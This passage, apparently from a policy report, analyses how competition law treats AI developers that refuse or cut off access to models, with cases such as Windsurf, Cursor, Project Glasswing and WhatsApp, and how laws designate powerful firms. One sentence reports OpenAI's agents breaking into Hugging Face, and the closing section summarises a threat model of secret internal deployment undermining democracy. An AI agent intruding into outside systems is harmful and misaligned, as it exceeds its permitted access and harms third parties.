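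If the refusal concerns intellectual property, it must also prevent the firm from making something new that customers may want and the owner does not offer. If a court treated model weights as intellectual property, a company that wanted to build a close copy of ChatGPT would fail this condition, but a company planning the first reliable tool for diagnosing a rare disease might meet it.

### Android Auto and the 2026 guidelines

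In February 2025, the same court limited the *Bronner* conditions in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make the system work with an Italian app for charging electric cars, citing security and the work of creating a new template for such apps. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million.

The court ruled that the strict conditions apply only when a firm has developed something solely for its own use. Google had built Android Auto to run other companies' apps, so the refusal could be an abuse even if the charging app could survive without it. Google could still justify a refusal if access would compromise the system's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop a solution within a reasonable time, and it could require a fair financial contribution in return.

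The European Commission built on this ruling in the access chapter of its September 2026 guidelines. Outside the *Bronner* cases, it asks whether the dominant firm has departed from normal competition and whether its conduct is capable of excluding competitors. An input does not have to be indispensable, but exclusion is more likely the more important the input is. A dominant firm may abuse its position by cutting off an existing customer that competes with it and places ordinary orders. Imposing unfair terms or responding slowly to requests can also be an abuse.

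For a dominant AI developer, the rules would probably work as follows:

| What the developer withholds | Test in EU law |
|---|---|
| A model it built only for internal use | The *Bronner* conditions |
| A model it sells to others, refused to a new customer | The general test of exclusion |
| A model that an existing customer and competitor already uses | The general test, with the cut-off as a recognized example of possible abuse |

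These rules treat a developer more leniently if it never offers its best model to anyone. The courts' reason is that a duty to share could discourage investment. But a developer that uses a powerful model internally may gain a long lead, and the *Bronner* conditions make it hard for anyone else to obtain access during that time. It is also unclear how a court would classify a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to sell and then shelved.

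### The American rules

American law leaves companies freer to refuse to deal with others. In 1919, the Supreme Court recognized a private company's general right to choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which the owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint lift ticket with the fourth and would not sell it tickets even at full retail price. The court upheld a verdict against the owner, which had given up profitable sales without a convincing business reason.

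In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court described the Aspen case as at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability. It also said that it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, although some lower courts had. In a 1983 case against AT&T, an appeals court required a plaintiff using the doctrine to show that a monopolist controlled the facility, that a competitor could not reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist had refused to share it, and that sharing was feasible.

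A developer that had never sold a model would therefore be very hard to sue in the United States for keeping it to itself. Ending a long and profitable relationship is closer to what happened in Aspen, but the developer could defend itself by giving a credible business reason. An app maker would also have to prove that the developer had monopoly power.

### When rivals catch up within months

If competitors will match a model within months, a court may decide that it is not indispensable. The European Commission says the time needed to duplicate an input is relevant, but does not specify a period. Whether a model is indispensable should depend partly on how long the business using it can wait for a substitute. Suppose an app maker loses access to the leading model and 10% of its remaining customers leave each month. If another developer matches the model after three months, the app maker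 still has 73% of its customers. After six months it has 53%, and it may already have run out of money.

Some customers could depend on the leading developer permanently even if no single model is hard to replace. If the leader releases a new model every six months and its competitors take six months to match each one, they can match its previous model but never its current one. A security firm defending against attackers who use the newest models would always need the leader's current model. A court that examined one model at a time could miss this dependence, because it would find that a substitute for each model was on its way.

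Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks authorities worry too much about such possibilities. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) points out that Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones but quickly lost their position after the iPhone appeared in 2007. He also argues that AI developers usually work with several large technology companies at once, so it is harder for any one of those companies to shut out competitors. Similarly, an app that runs on several models is harder for any one developer to shut out. But if today's leader loses its position in a few years, that will not help a customer who needs access this month.

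Open-weight models are a useful safeguard because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, but they may become unavailable for other reasons. Cursor based its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report, Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The committees reported that the United States had no open model that could match them on both price and performance. If Cursor dropped these models, it would depend more on American developers, even though none of those developers had changed its terms.

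### Whether a refusal would pay

Authorities reviewing a merger ask three questions about foreclosure. Could the merged company shut out competitors by denying them something they need? Would it have an incentive to do so, because it would gain more than it lost? Would doing so harm competition in the market as a whole?

Suppose a developer supplies a model to the maker of a legal app and also sells a legal app of its own. If it stopped supplying the app maker, it would lose $100 million a year in margin, which is revenue minus the cost of serving the customer. The app maker's customers would be worth $400 million a year in margin to the developer if they all moved to its own app. The result depends on how many would move:

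| Customers who move to the developer's app | Margin gained | Margin lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 million | $100 million | –$60 million |
| 25% | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |
| 40% | $160 million | $100 million | +$60 million |

The break-even point is 25%, which is the lost margin divided by the margin on all the customers. If the app maker could easily switch to another model, its customers would have little reason to leave, and the developer would have neither the ability nor the incentive to foreclose. If ten other good legal apps ran on other models, losing this one might barely affect competition.

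The calculation leaves out how other customers would react. If the refusal scared other app makers into moving business worth $80 million in margin to rival developers, the break-even point would rise to 45%, and a refusal at 40% would lose the developer $20 million. But a developer might accept a loss for several years to get rid of an app maker that could one day train a competing model.

A developer may also refuse for reasons other than profit. It may fear that criminals will misuse the app, distrust the app's owner, or want to please a government. If only 10% of customers would move, the test predicts that the developer will keep supplying the app maker. If the developer refuses anyway, the app maker still loses access to the model, even though the refusal loses the developer $60 million. An authority that looked only for a profitable refusal would underestimate this developer's leverage.

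### Pivotal suppliers

Electricity regulators have a way to measure dependence that does not rely on motives. Electricity is hard to store, so supply must match demand at every moment. A supplier is pivotal if the other suppliers could not meet total demand without it. The residual supply index, which California's grid operator developed in the early 2000s, expresses this as a ratio:

(total capacity – the firm's capacity) ÷ demand

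Suppose total capacity is 120 units, demand is 100, and one firm holds 35 units. The index is (120 – 35) ÷ 100 = 0.85. A result below 1 means the firm is pivotal. The other firms can supply at most 85 units, so buyers must get the last 15 from this one, at almost any price it asks. Yet it has only 29% of total capacity, and the European Commission would usually doubt that a firm with that share was dominant. At night, when demand falls to 80, the index rises to 1.06 and the firm is no longer pivotal.

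The index could work in a similar way for AI. Suppose hospitals need models to read 10 million scans a day, and only three developers have models that are accurate enough:

| Developer | Capacity per day | Index at 10 million scans | Index at 7 million scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 million | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 million | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| C | 3 million | 0.90 | 1.29 |

All three developers are pivotal at the higher level of demand, including C, which has a quarter of the capacity. If hospitals could postpone three million scans until a quieter day, none would be pivotal. Demand for AI should therefore include only work that users cannot delay or do another way. Spare time among human radiologists would count as capacity too.

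Capacity is harder to define for AI than for electricity. Shutting down a power station removes its capacity, but if developer A withdraws its model, the data centres that ran it still exist. A cloud company that rents those data centres to A could use them to run B's model instead, if its contract with A allowed this and B agreed. An authority should therefore subtract only the capacity that A could keep out of use. It should also leave out models that hospitals could not adopt in time, since a hospital that needs three months to test a new model cannot rely on B's spare capacity tomorrow.

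No authority is known to have calculated this index for AI, and developers do not publish the necessary data. An authority would need to know how many tasks of a given quality, not just how many tokens, each developer could handle at busy times. Even a rough estimate could reveal a danger that market shares do not show, especially while computing capacity is scarce.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Two coding tools have lost or nearly lost access to a leading developer's models after they changed owners or were expected to. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at the time that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Windsurf's chief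 executive complained about getting less than five days' notice.

A shortage of capacity is a legitimate reason to turn customers away, but it also makes foreclosure cheaper. In the legal app example, the developer lost $100 million in margin by refusing to supply the app maker. If its data centres were full, it could sell the freed capacity to other customers. If they brought in $90 million in margin, the refusal would cost only $10 million, and the break-even point would fall from 25% to 2.5%. Anthropic had its own coding tool, Claude Code, so an authority would have had reason to check for both a capacity shortage and foreclosure. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access to Claude after another start-up, Cognition, bought it in July.

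OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor after SpaceX bought the tool, but did not carry out the plan. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on August 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed a November 12 cutoff and ruled out supplying future models. It explained that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk's admission concerned distillation, the use of one model's output to train another. OpenAI also said that its more capable models gave it a greater responsibility to make sure customers kept to its terms.

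Cursor did not depend heavily on OpenAI, so it had little chance of showing that OpenAI's models were indispensable. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that they served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised to keep adding capacity for Claude in Cursor. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own API accounts.

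The refusal also offered OpenAI only a modest commercial gain. AI Central puts Cursor's annualized revenue at roughly $4 billion. If revenue were proportional to traffic, OpenAI's models would account for about $200 million of it, and only some of those users would have moved to Codex. These figures fit OpenAI's explanation that it distrusted Cursor's new owner, though they don't rule out a wish to hurt a competitor. Truell said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", and other app makers may have become more cautious about relying on it.

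Cursor's strongest argument in Europe would have been that OpenAI was cutting off an existing customer that competed with it. Cursor would not have had to show that OpenAI's models were indispensable, but it would have had to show that OpenAI was dominant, and no authority has found that it is. The European Commission accepts that a dominant firm may protect itself against customers that do not trade fairly, but asks whether it could have done so in a way that restricted competition less.

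A less restrictive solution proved possible. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on November 12 without setting a new deadline. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement gives Grok Build all the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and strengthens the protections on how others may use the models and their output. OpenAI said that technical progress by the two companies had made the agreement possible.

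OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models probably gave it leverage, even though it never carried the threat out, since the new contract protects OpenAI better than the old one. The companies have not published the financial terms or explained the new protections, so it is unclear how much SpaceX conceded. SpaceX may have had leverage too. Clubic relays speculation by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, but notes that nothing confirms this.

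### Project Glasswing and the safety justification

In April 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The model had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because Anthropic feared that attackers would use it against critical infrastructure, it formed Project Glasswing, a group of companies that maintain such infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the security firm CrowdStrike. They could use the model only to find and fix flaws.

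Madhavi Singh argued that month in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project might break Section 1 of the Sherman Act. This section forbids agreements that restrain trade, and it applies even to companies without a monopoly. Singh worried that members could use the information they share to align their market behaviour. Companies left out could also fall behind. Google can use Mythos to repair its browser while smaller rivals cannot, and CrowdStrike has an advantage over smaller security firms. Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies counted as critical.

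The argument about information sharing is easier to make than the one about exclusion. The members evidently agreed to cooperate, but Anthropic may have decided on its own whom to leave out, and American law generally lets a company choose its customers. If the members had agreed with Anthropic to keep competitors out, the exclusion would look more like a group boycott. Even then, under a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, a court would not automatically condemn it unless the joint venture had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competition. Lawyers would have to argue over whether other companies could protect themselves without Mythos.

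Outside those automatic cases, a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that an agreement can be unlawful even if the companies' safety reasons are sincere. Singh recalls that OpenAI once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but its release did not lead to large-scale harm. That history is a reason to demand proof of danger, but it is weak evidence about Mythos, which is far more capable. The general danger is real, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face three months after Singh wrote.

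Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department could ask for limits on how long the members have exclusive access and what information they share. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it quickly wrote such letters for medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate. Companies have little other official guidance, because the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. AI Central reports that a consultation on new guidelines closed in May 2026 without producing any.

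In Europe, a dominant developer that withheld a model for safety reasons would have to prove that safety justified doing so. The European Commission accepts public safety as a possible justification, and says a safety objective can be considered genuine if it comes from legislation, official guidance or an impartial process for setting standards. A developer's own rulebook, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is none of these. A developer would therefore have a stronger case if a public body had set the threshold for withholding the model.

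European courts have been sceptical of companies that take it upon themselves to enforce safety. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails with its products, claiming they were dangerous. In 1991, a court ruled that it was not Hilti's job to remove products it considered unsafe from the market. Anthropic's position is different because it is withholding its own model, which strangers could use to attack third parties. But it would still have to show that its restrictions go no further than necessary. For example, excluding all small security firms would be hard to defend if Anthropic could safely vet them and give them access.

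### Meta's terms for rival assistants

An AI developer may also depend on another company to reach its users. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms for businesses that message customers on WhatsApp. From January 2026, it barred companies from using this service to offer general-purpose AI assistants, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Meta said that the assistants strained systems it had built to help businesses talk to their customers, and argued that AI companies could reach people in other ways, such as through app stores and their own websites.

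Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December 2025, and Brazil's did the same in January 2026. The European Commission ordered Meta to restore access in June. If the authorities had applied the *Bronner* conditions, Meta's point about app stores would have been a strong defence, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users outside WhatsApp. But Meta had built the service for other companies, and its rivals had already been using it. Since the Android Auto ruling, an authority does not have to show that such a service is indispensable.

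Meta's technical argument would be stronger if assistants did overload the business service. An authority could compare the load they create with that of other heavy users, and ask whether traffic limits or a fair charge would solve the problem. It could also ask why Meta AI was allowed to remain. Meta may have a good answer, since its own assistant does not have to use the business service.

The Commission can impose interim measures like this one when it sees an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The order took effect about five months after the ban. This is quick for competition law, where a full investigation can take years. But in five months a leading AI developer may have replaced the model its rivals were trying to match.

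## Designation: naming a firm as powerful without a merger or an abuse

The European Commission could order Meta to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp only after Meta had shut them out. Merger review could not have prevented the ban, because Meta had not bought another company. Some laws instead let an authority designate a firm as powerful because of the position it holds. The firm then has special duties, even if it has made no acquisition and done nothing wrong.

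The main argument for designation is speed. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) argues that separate competition cases would have cost more and taken significantly longer to produce the same benefits. The Commission designated its first group of firms in September 2023, and they had to comply by March 2024. But an authority that imposes duties on firms without finding an abuse needs a defensible way to choose them.

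### Gatekeepers in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates gatekeepers, large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market and provide a "core platform service" that is an important gateway between businesses and end users. Its position must also be entrenched and durable, or foreseeably become so in the near future. The Act presumes all this if a firm meets three numerical conditions:

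- The firm had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same core platform service in at least three member states.
- In the last financial year, the service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

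A firm that meets the numerical thresholds can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission accepted this argument for Microsoft's search engine Bing in February 2024. The Commission can also designate a firm that falls below the thresholds, as it did two months later for Apple's tablet operating system.

*Digital Markets Act*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, lists search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants among the core platform services, but not AI models. The Commission therefore could not designate OpenAI simply for having the best model, even though the company is worth far more than €75 billion. It would have to show that ChatGPT, for example, was a search engine or a virtual assistant.

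The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, in doing so, gives access to other services or controls devices. An AI agent that books a restaurant table fits this definition better than a chatbot that only answers questions. An assistant's business users are the developers whose apps work through it. A hospital that uses a model to read scans would therefore not count towards the 10,000 business users, even if it depended on the model.

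#### The 2026 review

When the Commission published its review in April 2026, it had designated seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) for 23 services. Several of these companies develop AI models, but none of the 23 services was an AI assistant, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been designated.

The European Commission concluded that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) did not need revising. It will monitor AI as a priority, assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, and consider updating the obligations that apply to AI. The Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers about the findings, adds that the criteria for designation will stay the same. An AI tool built into a designated service, such as a search engine, may already fall under the Act, while a separate assistant may need its own designation.

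The Commission could impose AI-related obligations on Google without designating Google's own assistant, Gemini, because Google already had a designation based on its position in operating systems and search. In July 2026, the Commission specified which Android features, including voice activation, Google must open to competing AI assistants, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google must also share search data with AI services that have a search function. It has appealed against both decisions.

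The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, called the review a missed opportunity to address AI and cloud computing. The European Commission has since taken the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers, although neither meets the numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, press release, June 25, 2026). It cited their scale, their investments and the cost of switching away from them. It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers choose a cloud provider.

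*Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, puts the worldwide market shares of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services at 28% and 21%. If their shares in Europe are similar, both are below the Commission's 40% guideline for dominance, so designation could reach firms that the rules on dominance would probably miss. Amazon says competition in Europe is healthy, and Microsoft says regulators are ignoring the growth of Google's cloud business. On November 30, Reuters' sources expected a final decision within weeks.

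#### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with the risks that online services create for society. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had counted about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million.

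According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks to elections, minors and public security, among other things. The designation shows that ChatGPT reaches many people, but not that they would struggle to switch to Claude or Gemini, which the Commission did not have to consider.

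### Britain and Germany

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA give a firm strategic market status in a particular digital activity, such as internet search. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, which the CMA must assess by looking at least five years ahead. The CMA could not easily meet that requirement if it doubted whether today's leading AI developer would still lead in five years.

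The firm must also have a position of strategic significance. The CMA can find this if the firm is very large in the activity, if many other businesses rely on it, if it could extend its power into other activities, or if it can determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave. The last ground comes close to leverage, but the firm must have market power as well.

The CMA can designate a firm only if its group also has turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. In October 2025, it gave Google strategic market status in general search, including the AI-written summaries that appear among search results. It left out the Gemini assistant but said it would keep that decision under review.

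Section 19a of Germany's competition act, which took effect in 2021, lets the Federal Cartel Office find that a firm has "paramount significance for competition across markets". The section sets no numerical thresholds for this finding. The office considers whether the firm is dominant in any market, its financial strength, its links between different stages of production, its access to data, and how much other businesses depend on it to buy and sell. The finding lasts five years.

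By the end of 2024, the Cartel Office had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. All five have AI businesses, but the office designated each of them because of a collection of services that reinforce one another. Section 19a applies only to firms with substantial activity in networks or in markets that bring different groups of users together, such as buyers and sellers, so a developer that only sells access to a model might not qualify.

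### Banks whose failure would harm others

Gatekeeper laws designate firms for their power in a market, whereas financial regulators designate banks for the damage that others would suffer if they failed. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, designed a method for identifying global systemically important banks that estimates how much harm a bank's failure would do to the financial system, regardless of how likely the failure is. A developer's leverage likewise depends on what it could do, however unlikely it is to do it.

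The method gives equal weight to five categories:

- Size is the bank's total exposures, broadly its loans, investments and other commitments.
- Interconnectedness covers what it owes to other financial institutions and what they owe to it.
- Substitutability measures its role in services such as payments and holding securities for clients.
- Complexity includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value.
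- Cross-border activity covers its claims and debts abroad.

In each category, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 3% of all exposures therefore scores 300 for size. Where a category has several indicators, the method combines the bank's shares of each. The score for substitutability cannot exceed 500. An invented bank might score as follows:

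| Category | Share of the sample total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 2.5% | 250 |
| Substitutability | 8% | 500 (reduced from 800) |
| Complexity | 3.5% | 350 |
| Cross-border activity | 2% | 200 |
| Average | | 320 |

A bank that scores 130 or more joins the list, and supervisors can use their judgment to add one that scores less. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital. At 320, this bank would need extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Without the limit on substitutability, it would score 380 and need 2%.

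An authority could adapt most of the categories to AI developers:

| Category | Possible measure for a developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Revenue, or the number of tasks its models complete | Tasks differ greatly in importance |
| Interconnectedness | Hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on its models | Many reach the models through another company's app |
| Substitutability | Share of critical tasks that no other available model can do | Someone has to test the alternatives |
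| Complexity | Number of other systems that its agents operate | A weak match for the bank indicators |
| Cross-border activity | Use outside the developer's home country | Billing addresses may mislead |

Developers could supply the figures for size and foreign use from their own records. Substitutability is the most informative category for leverage and the hardest to measure. Supervisors collect the bank data every year under common definitions, but nobody collects comparable data from AI developers.

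Copying the formula unchanged would give a low score to the kind of developer that matters most here. Suppose developer A has 90% of the critical tasks that others cannot do, but only 5% in each of the other four categories, while developer B has 20% in all five. The limit on substitutability reduces A's score from 2,200 to 500, and B's from 2,000 to 1,700. The Basel Committee introduced the limit because the category was having more effect than intended on banks with a very large role in payments and similar services. For AI, an authority would probably want the category to have a large effect, and might treat a high score in it as sufficient for designation.

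The scores are also relative, so if every bank doubled in size, no bank's score for size would change. Likewise, if all developers' models became twice as important to hospitals, the developers' scores would stay the same even though hospitals would be more exposed to every developer's decisions.

### Critical technology suppliers

EU financial law also designates companies that are not banks. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, Europe's financial supervisors identify the technology suppliers that are critical to banks, insurers and other financial firms. They consider how a supplier's large-scale failure would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

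Much of the evidence comes from customers. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and supervisors can combine these to find a supplier on which many firms depend. The rules also count reliance through subcontractors. If twenty banks used Claude through different software companies, supervisors might find a shared dependence on Anthropic that no single bank could see.

The supervisors' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses a chatbot only to draft letters can do without it for a week, so that use would not make the developer critical, but a bank that relies on the model to detect fraud might not manage that long without it. A similar law for hospitals or power companies could identify developers with leverage over them, as long as it covered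 deliberate withdrawal of service as well as technical failure.

### The compute threshold in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act designates models, applying special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For many language models, this number can be estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold.

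The compute threshold applies in the same way whether the developer has ten customers or 100 million. Compute is a rough indicator of what a model can do, and the developer knows the figure before release, but it is a poor measure of the developer's market position. If five companies trained equally good models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each, all five models would exceed the threshold, even though customers could switch freely among them.

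The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In deciding, it may consider the number of users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. None of the listed criteria covers whether those users have an alternative. A model that a developer uses only internally may fall outside these rules, even if it is the most capable one in existence.

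### Two hard cases

A small developer might have the most capable model in the world and sell it to 200 companies, while a large technology company might have an ordinary model that 100 million Europeans use because it came with their phones.

| Designation | Small developer, best model | Large company, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| EU gatekeeper | Unlikely, with so few users | Likely, if its assistant counts as a core platform service |
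| UK strategic market status | Impossible below the minimum turnover | Possible, if its market power is entrenched |
| German section 19a | Unlikely without power across several markets | Likely, if it runs several connected services |
| Critical supplier to finance | Possible, if important banks cannot replace the model | Only if financial firms rely on it |
| AI Act systemic risk | Likely, because of compute or capability | Depends on the model |

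The gatekeeper rules largely fail to cover the small developer, even if its 200 customers include most of Europe's electricity networks. A high market value might bring it closer to the gatekeeper thresholds, because investors pay for future profits. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was reportedly worth $32 billion in 2025 without having released a product. But the small developer would still not meet the threshold of 45 million users.

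The AI Act would probably cover the small developer's model, but its rules concern accidents, misuse and loss of control, not the developer's power to choose which electricity networks can protect themselves. The test for critical suppliers comes closest to covering that power, because a supplier can meet it with a few important customers who have no alternative, but it currently applies only to finance.

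The large company is easier to designate, but it may not have much leverage over deployment. If it withdrew its model, most users could install a better one the same day. Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that this will change as companies replace chatbots with agents.

His reason is lock-in. An agent that knows its user's preferences and works through their email, calendar and bank account is much harder to leave than a chatbot, even if the underlying models are interchangeable for most tasks.

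Such an agent would give its owner leverage over businesses as well as users. A hotel might have to pay commission to appear among an agent's suggestions, just as it pays a booking website today. Von Thun accepts that the market for agents is still competitive, but expects large companies to tip it in their favour by bundling agents with products such as Android, WhatsApp and Office. Gatekeeper rules suit this kind of power well because it comes from standing between businesses and their customers, but they are much less suited to the power to withhold a unique capability.

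### Fixed thresholds and judgment

Fixed thresholds can become outdated quickly. If the compute used to train leading models grew fourfold each year, a threshold set at the frontier would be one sixty-fourth of the frontier level after three years, and would cover many models that nobody considers exceptional. Better training methods cause the opposite problem. If developers learned to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, a model that once needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need 5 × 10²⁴ and fall outside the presumption. Thresholds based on user numbers may become outdated more slowly, but they miss a developer whose importance grows faster than its customer base.

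Defenders of these laws can reply that the numerical thresholds are only a starting point. The Commission can also designate gatekeepers and AI models on qualitative grounds, and it can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. Broad definitions also help the laws cover new services. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) takes the decision on ChatGPT as confirmation that the Digital Services Act can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

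Such judgments take time, however. The Commission opened its investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025 and had not reached a final decision a year later. Once designated, the companies would have another six months to comply. That delay may be tolerable in cloud computing, where the same companies have led for years, but it would be too long for an AI developer whose lead lasts six months, unless the authority acted on the prospect of an entrenched position.

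Qualitative designation also covers only the categories that legislators chose. Vaithyanathan mentions proposals to add foundation models to the list of core platform services. That would require amending the Digital Markets Act, and the small developer might still not qualify, because designation would still depend on being a gateway between businesses and end users. An authority concerned with deployment would need different grounds for designation, such as the number of essential services that could not replace a model in time.

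Wider discretion would also have drawbacks. A developer can check its turnover or training compute against a numerical threshold, but it cannot easily predict whether officials will consider it indispensable. It might stop selling to hospitals to avoid being designated, or lobby the officials who decide. An authority could limit this uncertainty by using numbers to choose which developers to examine, and judgment to decide which of them to designate. It would also need to review each designation regularly. The Commission withdrew Facebook Marketplace's gatekeeper status in April 2025, and a leading AI model could lose its importance much faster than an online marketplace.

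## Effects that market tests do not measure

A developer can use a powerful model to gain research, military or political power without selling the model. Anyone who uses competition law to judge power over transformative AI assumes that other harms matter most: high prices, poor quality, limited choice and slow innovation.

### Power without sales

The argument against relying on market tests has five steps:

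1. A market test measures what a developer supplies and how easily customers could get the same thing elsewhere.
2. A developer can also use its model itself, for example to design better models, find flaws in other people's computers or plan a political campaign.
3. These uses can change what other people are able to do, even if those people are not customers.
4. The developer sells nothing when it uses the model in these ways, so they add nothing to its market share.
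5. A low market share therefore does not prove that a developer has little power.

A developer's market share can fall because it keeps more computing capacity for its own research. Suppose developers A and B each have 100 units of capacity, sell 80 and use 20 for research. Each has half the market, and the HHI is 5,000. A then sells only 20 units and uses 80 for research. If B's sales stay the same, A's share falls to 20%, B's rises to 80% and the HHI rises to 6,800. An authority would probably start to worry about B, although A has quadrupled the capacity it uses for research.

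Defenders of market tests can reasonably reply that most developers need customers to pay for their computing capacity, so a developer that becomes powerful will usually have large sales at some point. They can also reply that competition limits political power, because a developer cannot easily dominate a country if its competitors have equally good models. But this second reply assumes that competitors' models are at least almost as good, which is hard to check when companies don't release their best models.

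### Internal deployment as a source of power

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety organization Apollo Research, explains how a developer could gain power from a model it keeps to itself. According to the report, a model deployed internally may have fewer safeguards than a publicly released one, and a few employees may have access that nobody else has. The developer can also apply the model to its most valuable work, above all AI research.

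Researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive employees. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers might gain the equivalent of tens of millions more, within the limits of its computing capacity. It could then build a better model, which would do the research faster. Selling access would bring in revenue, but it would also give competitors the same tool and reveal how far the developer had advanced. Stix and colleagues therefore expect developers to have growing reasons to keep their best models off the market.

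In the scenario that most concerns them here, this process speeds up until one company has far greater capabilities than outsiders realize. The company could then weaken democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. No developer is known to have done this.

The evidence that developers hold models back is limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases suggest that outsiders can be half a year behind, but they don't show that either company used the time to gain power. Developers also need time to test a model, and Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI for its caution over Voice Engine, a speech model it kept internal for more than a year.

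Events in 2026 mostly contradicted the prediction that developers would stop selling their best models. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale within weeks of giving it to its own staff, and Anthropic can hardly pay its huge computing bills without customers. A possible exception is Safe Superintelligence, which plans to make nothing but a safe superintelligence. It could use investors' money to build the world's most capable model while having no market share.

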